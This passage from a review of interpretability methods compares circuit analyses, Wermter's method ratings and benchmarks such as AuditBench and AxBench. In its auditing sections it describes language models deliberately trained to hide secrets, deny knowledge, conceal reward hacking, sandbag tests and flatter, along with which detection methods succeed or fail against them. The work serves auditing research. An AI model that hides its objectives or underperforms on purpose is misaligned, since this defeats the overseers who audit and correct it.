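Some of this variety is trivial. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that adding a variable with no influence on the output creates a new circuit that is just as faithful. Such additions could account for some of the 85 circuits, but they don't explain why two different algorithms both pass every swap.

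Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for the same problem in language models. They extracted 75 circuits for copying a token from earlier in the text, using five Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and varying only how common the tokens were. The circuits had different connections, but circuits found with rare tokens also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping activations between rare and common tokens also worked. The researchers concluded that the circuits were different samples of the same computation. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to use two separate rules, and the tests distinguished them.

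They also found that a common way of scoring circuits gives scores that are too high. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in a circuit, including connections the search did not select. This raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

Their reassuring conclusion may not hold in general. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied defensible choices in the analysis and obtained circuits that were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested every subset of selected groups of neurons and found that alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

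### Does an account have to be unique?

One reply is that an account only needs to be useful. Méloux and colleagues cite the dispute over dormant pathways, in which defenders of alignment search argued that its explanations still let people predict and control the model. Physics also has different formulations of mechanics that make the same predictions.

This is reasonable if the purpose is clear, but an account that works for one purpose can fail for a very similar one. Accounts A and B are equally useful as long as nothing in the tiny network breaks. But suppose someone wants to know what the network will answer for (1, 1) if hidden unit 2 breaks. If the unit is stuck at zero, the network answers yes, as account A predicts. If it is stuck at 0.27, the network answers no, as account B predicts.

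The other reply is that stricter criteria leave fewer candidate accounts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends swaps over ablation for this reason, since swaps test more specific hypotheses about the network. Méloux and colleagues suggest also requiring a justification for what an account leaves out. Parameter decomposition already applies a similar criterion by requiring that unnecessary parts be removable in any combination.

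Preferring the simplest account is of limited help, because two accounts can be equally simple. Proving that an account is the simplest also takes a lot of computation. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) points out that one example is enough to show that some circuit of a given size works, but showing that no smaller circuit works requires ruling out all of them. For a circuit with 10 of a network's 20 components, there are about 432,000 smaller sets of components to rule out.

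When several accounts remain, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them, or at least how much they vary, not just the one the method happened to return. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the search and keeping only the connections that most runs select. That requires a lot of computation, since their 75 circuits took about 736 hours of GPU time.

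## What happened when several methods were run on one network?

Wermter ran five methods on his phrase-labelling network, then rated each low, medium or high on eight criteria. In more recent studies, researchers hide a fact or habit in a language model and count how often each method helps someone find it.

### Wermter's ratings

These are Wermter's ratings. High is good in every row except computational effort:

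| | Errors during training | Weight diagram | Cluster tree | Principal components | State machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the method uses | outputs | weights | hidden activations | hidden activations | hidden activations and outputs |
| Level of understanding | high | low | medium | medium | high |
| Support for recurrent networks | low | low | low | low | high |
| Structural relationships | low | low | medium | medium | high |
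| Integration with symbolic knowledge | low | low | medium | medium | high |
| Flexibility in level of detail | low | low | medium | medium | high |
| Computational effort | low | low | medium | medium | medium |
| Ease of interpretation | high | low | medium | medium | high |
| Generality | high | high | high | high | medium |

"Integration with symbolic knowledge" means a programmer can combine the result with hand-written rules or state machines. "Generality" means the method also works on other kinds of network.

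Wermter concludes that no single technique is best and that the choice depends on what the analyst wants to know. Even so, the state machine gets the top rating on six of the eight criteria. Some of these criteria seem to measure the same quality, because the rows for structure, integration and flexibility are identical, as are the rows for understanding and ease. The cluster tree and the principal components have the same rating in every row, so the table is no help in choosing between them.

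The ratings are one author's judgement, and he reports no measurements to support them. He rates only two methods high on level of understanding, the state machine and the analysis of errors during training, and he introduced both. The state machine may well deserve its rating, because it is the only one of the five methods that shows how "in" changes the label of a later "the".

The network was also unusually easy to analyze. The eight states of its machine fit in one diagram, and the network made no errors that needed explaining. Wermter's larger system labelled phrases correctly for 84% of the words in its test data. An engineer would probably most want to understand the other 16%, and the ratings don't show which method would help.

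None of the criteria measures faithfulness to the network. The four-state machine that can be built by hand from Wermter's 76 words would also deserve a high rating for understanding, structure and ease, although it was never extracted from a network. To find out which method gives correct answers, researchers need a network whose workings they already know.

### Language models with a secret

One way to get such a network is to train the truth into it. Researchers call a language model that they have altered for this kind of study a model organism. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, made three kinds, each of which uses a fact but denies knowing it:

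- One model has a secret word, such as "gold". It gives hints about the word but never says it.
- Another receives an extra instruction in an encoded form, such as "reply in Polish". It follows the instruction but does not reveal what it says.
- A third answers questions as if it knew whether the user is a man or a woman, but says it has no such information.

A smaller language model, the auditor, then had to guess the secret. It was given the kind of secret, one exchange with the model, and the results of one method. It had one guess at the word or the gender, and five at the instruction.

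Some of the exchanges were direct attempts to make the model reveal its secret. These are the auditor's scores on them. For the instruction, the score is the similarity of its best guess to the real instruction, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| What the auditor received | Secret word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exchange only | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| Logit lens | 4.1 | 21.4 | 66.2 |
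| Tokens most similar to the activations | 2.8 | 52.2 | 57.9 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature descriptions | 1.4 | 26.3 | 87.0 |
| Sparse autoencoder, tokens closest to the features | 2.9 | 42.5 | 60.7 |
| Best output-based technique | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |

The most successful output-based techniques change the form of the conversation so that the model's training to keep secrets has less effect. They came first in all three settings and scored above 90 in two of them. Simpler techniques, such as sampling more random answers, helped little.

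Every internal method beat using the exchange alone, but none was consistently the best. Feature descriptions were the best internal method for finding the user's gender but almost useless for finding the secret word. Random guessing would score 50 on gender, so the other internal methods helped only modestly on that task.

Cywiński and colleagues explain the weaker results by noting that a model can refuse to answer without using the secret word. To turn down "What is your word?", it only needs to recognize that someone is asking for the word. If the model doesn't use "gold" to refuse, its activations contain no sign of the word for the logit lens or an autoencoder to find. The word is still stored in the weights, but these methods read only the activations of a particular run.

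The results for ordinary requests support this explanation. When a user asks for a hint, the model has to use the word:

| What the auditor received | Secret word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exchange only | 42.1 | 23.7 | 51.8 |
| Logit lens | 84.0 | 18.5 | 68.2 |
| Tokens most similar to the activations | 85.1 | 48.8 | 55.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature descriptions | 62.4 | 19.9 | 85.4 |
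| Sparse autoencoder, tokens closest to the features | 84.7 | 35.0 | 57.6 |

For the secret word, the auditor's score with the logit lens rose from 4.1 to 84.0. Part of this rise comes from the hints, since the auditor scored 42.1 with them and no internal method. For the encoded instruction, the logit lens and the feature descriptions made the auditor slightly worse. Cywiński and colleagues did not test the output-based techniques on these requests, so the second table does not show whether they would still have scored highest.

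As a check that the information came from the secret, the auditor also received tokens and descriptions from the original model, which had not learned a secret. For the secret word, this lowered the score from 42.1 to between 8.9 and 29.9, because the irrelevant material misled the auditor.

The output-based techniques did poorly on the secret word for a different reason. Training had strongly suppressed that one English word, and variants that avoided the word did notably better.

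The internal methods looked better in an earlier draft of the paper. In that draft, the training data for the secret word and the user's gender contained only examples about the secret, which biased the models' activations towards it. For the secret word, this made the internal methods unrealistically effective. For the published version, the researchers added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data. The ranking therefore depends partly on how the researchers trained the model.

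### Auditing games

The auditor in these experiments knew what kind of secret the model had, whereas investigators in an auditing game have to find out what is wrong with a model without being told. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two such games from 2025. In one, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue reward hacking (getting high scores in training without doing what the developers want) and to hide this objective. Three of four teams of human investigators found it. In the other, by Taylor and colleagues, access to outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

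Four teams and one model are too few to rank methods, and people who have learned the answer cannot repeat the test. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, invented citations or a hidden preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Each behaviour has four versions because they used two ways of teaching it and two ways of training the model not to confess.

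The investigator could always talk to the model, and in most conditions it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it listed ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. With 13 conditions and 16 attempts per model, there were 11,648 investigations.

| Additional tool | What it uses | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | outputs | 35.5% |
| Three output-based techniques, with a helper model that writes many varied inputs | outputs | 51.6% to 58.0% |
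| The same three without the helper | outputs | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Records of automated test conversations | outputs | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | hidden activations | 22.3% |

The results depended on the helper because the investigator rarely used the techniques well by itself. In two-thirds of the investigations where it could give the model raw text to continue, the investigator never did so.

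That technique had the highest score with the helper, averaging 58.0%, but its success rate varied greatly with how the models were trained. Half had learned their behaviour from documents that described it, and half from conversations that demonstrated it. On the models trained on documents, the technique succeeded in 86.6% of investigations when the training against confessing was weaker and 82.6% when it was stronger. Based on the published average, the success rate for the models trained on conversations works out to only about 31%. A model trained on documents is probably more likely to reveal its behaviour when it has to continue a document.

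The effect of the internal tools depended even more on the type of model. On models built with documents and the weaker training against confessing, the five internal tools raised the investigator's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models built with conversations and the weaker training, they made almost no difference. On models given the stronger training, the success rate was 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points lower with the tools than without. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model.

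A tool that helps little on average can still be useful for a particular behaviour. On one version of the model, the investigator found one behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation, in only 1 of 16 attempts. With a sparse autoencoder, which showed active features for AI governance and criticism of government, it asked about AI policy and succeeded in 8 of 16. It succeeded in 14 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe activations in words, and in 15 with each of two output-based tools.

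Another behaviour was giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, an AI company. None of the internal tools helped to find it. One output-based tool produced text in which invented users claimed to work at Anthropic, which led the investigator to compare how the model treated people from different companies. The investigator then succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

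These figures depend on both the tool and its user. In one model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder showed a relevant feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about coding and puzzles. Honesty steering often produced confessions to faults the model did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads. A human expert might use the same tools better, so the low scores do not prove that the activations lack useful information.

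### Test models that are easier or harder to read

The way researchers make a test model can also change how well internal methods work. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 80 small models that others had trained to follow a secret rule, such as one about whether to buy a car. The models kept about 86% of the original model's score on a conversation test, but only 47% of its score on a measure of how natural their written reasoning looked.

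Wang and colleagues retrained all 80 models with a method that uses pairs of better and worse answers, which did less damage. They then compared how much each model's general abilities recovered with how much better nine interpretability tools worked on it. The logit lens improved most on the models whose abilities recovered most. In a second collection of 19 models with harmless quirks, the logit lens also worked better on models that scored higher on a general knowledge test, with a correlation of 0.76.

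The evidence is a correlation from a small sample of 19 models with only three different quirks, but it suggests that damage from training can make the logit lens look worse than it would on an ordinary model. The narrow training data in the earlier draft by Cywiński and colleagues had the opposite effect. Without checking how a test model differs from the original, a reader can't tell whether a benchmark overstates or understates how well internal methods work.

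### Finding a concept and steering with it

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on concepts chosen in advance, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, rather than on secrets or hidden behaviours that an investigator has to discover. It used 500 concepts per layer, for two layers each in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. A language model helped produce 144 labelled training examples for each concept. The benchmark tested how well each method could detect the concept in new text and make the Gemma model include it in its answers.

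For detection, the test texts included difficult cases in which a related word had a different meaning. For steering, another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points gets 1.5 overall. An answer with a zero in any category gets 0, so a method can't win by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" and ignore the question.

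| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| One direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Instruction in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
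| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |

The linear probe is among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. This can happen when hidden units share noise. Suppose a concept raises hidden unit 1 by 1, and units 1 and 2 both contain the same random noise n. The activations are then (1 + n, n) with the concept and (n, n) without it. The direction (1, −1) cancels the noise and detects the concept perfectly, but adding it to the activations also lowers unit 2, which the concept never does. The difference between the average activations with and without the concept is (1, 0). This direction detects the concept less reliably here because it doesn't cancel the noise, but adding it changes only unit 1.

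This may be why the difference of averages steered better than the probe, although Wu and colleagues did not test this explanation. Similarly, in Bullinaria's reading network, the directions that best separated two vowels were not the ones the network used.

Counting words, without using the model's activations, gave a detection score of 0.914. A method can therefore do well on this task without showing that the model represents a concept. Language models wrote the texts with instructions to include the concept, so certain words probably revealed it.

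Sparse autoencoders did badly at detection when the researchers chose a feature by its published description, and much better when they chose it using labelled examples, so the descriptions caused many of the failures. Steering did not improve along with detection, and its score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that autoencoders can steer much better than this. They compared the features of Gemma-2-9B with the topic tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They kept the 50 best matches and adjusted the steering strength for each feature. On several of the sites, the features steered about as well as the LoRA reference in *AxBench*, but less well than a written instruction.

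This comparison is less direct than it looks because Wu and colleagues sampled their concepts from a list, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen kept those that closely matched a feature. The LoRA score came from the original concepts, not the new ones. Written instructions also worked better with the new concepts, so these may have been easier. Jørgensen and Hansen do show that the gap between features and instructions in including the concept nearly disappeared, which suggests that the features do influence the topic. Their results are good evidence that careful selection helps, but weaker evidence that autoencoders can match LoRA on any given concept.

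### What the methods cost

The methods in these comparisons needed different kinds of access and preparation:

| Method | Access | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation or instruction in words | ordinary chat | a suitable prompt |
| Stronger output-based techniques | control over the exact form of the input | varied inputs, often from a second language model |
| Logit lens | hidden activations and output weights | choice of layers and positions |
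| Difference of averages or linear probe | hidden activations | 144 labelled examples per concept in *AxBench* |
| Sparse autoencoder | hidden activations | a trained autoencoder and a way to interpret its features |
| Activation oracle | hidden activations | a second language model trained to describe activations |
| LoRA | weights that the user can train | 72 positive examples per concept in *AxBench* |

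Cywiński and colleagues note that some of their output-based techniques require forms of input that a standard chatbot interface does not offer, so not every chatbot user could apply them. Steering with any of the internal methods requires the ability to change activations during a run as well as read them.

Labelled data was cheap when a language model produced it. Each example in *AxBench* cost less than $0.00006, so the 144 for a concept cost less than one cent. Korznikov and colleagues needed half a day of computation for each autoencoder. A probe would take far less work for someone who needs one known concept. An autoencoder covers thousands of features at once, and obtaining one takes almost no work if an analyst can download it. Cywiński and colleagues chose their models partly because public autoencoders existed for them. Jørgensen and Hansen also used public ones, and could usually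 run their whole experiment for one site within 24 hours on an H100 machine.

The auditing comparison did not equalize computation. Each investigation had a limit of 25,000 tokens, but that limit did not include the tools' output. For example, the records of test conversations came from running 106 scenarios on each model.

Human time is the hardest resource to compare. Sheshadri and colleagues had to develop several stages of filtering before the investigator could use the results from the autoencoder and the activation oracle, and they set aside 12 of the models for developing tools. They measured success rates but not the hours this work took. Gao and colleagues give one of the few published figures, about a day per circuit, which doesn't include the time needed to find the circuit.

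### Why the rankings change

In both the secret-knowledge experiment and *AuditBench*, the best output-based techniques beat every internal method on average. The two studies are not fully independent, since three researchers worked on both. Both also used models that had learned their secrets through a short period of additional training, so the result may not hold for behaviour that emerges gradually in ordinary training.

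Output-only access may have failed in Taylor and colleagues' game because the secret was of a different kind. When the secret is the user's gender, a model's ordinary answers reveal it, and a suitable input can make the model state it. But if a model hides an ability by deliberately doing badly on a test, its wrong answers can look just like those of a model that lacks the ability, so an investigator has less evidence.

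Two studies also found that sparse autoencoders do worse than simpler methods when a researcher has labelled examples of a known concept. *AxBench* found this for detection with its published feature descriptions, and Kantamneni and colleagues found it on 113 other tasks. The ranking changes when the task is to steer the model, because a direction that separates texts well may not control the output. In *AxBench*, for example, an autoencoder feature steered better than a linear probe, although the probe was much better at detection.

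The training objective can change which method looks better, even on a single task. Parameter decomposition looked better than transcoders until Bushnaq and colleagues trained and tested both on matched objectives.

Nobody has tested Wermter's ranking in the same way. The language-model comparisons used outputs and hidden activations, but no investigator had to read weights or a state machine. Researchers have compared several ways of extracting state machines from networks with known rules, but did not compare the results with a weight diagram or a cluster tree. Wermter's claim that a state machine gives a better understanding of a recurrent network is plausible, but still rests on his own assessment of three hidden units.
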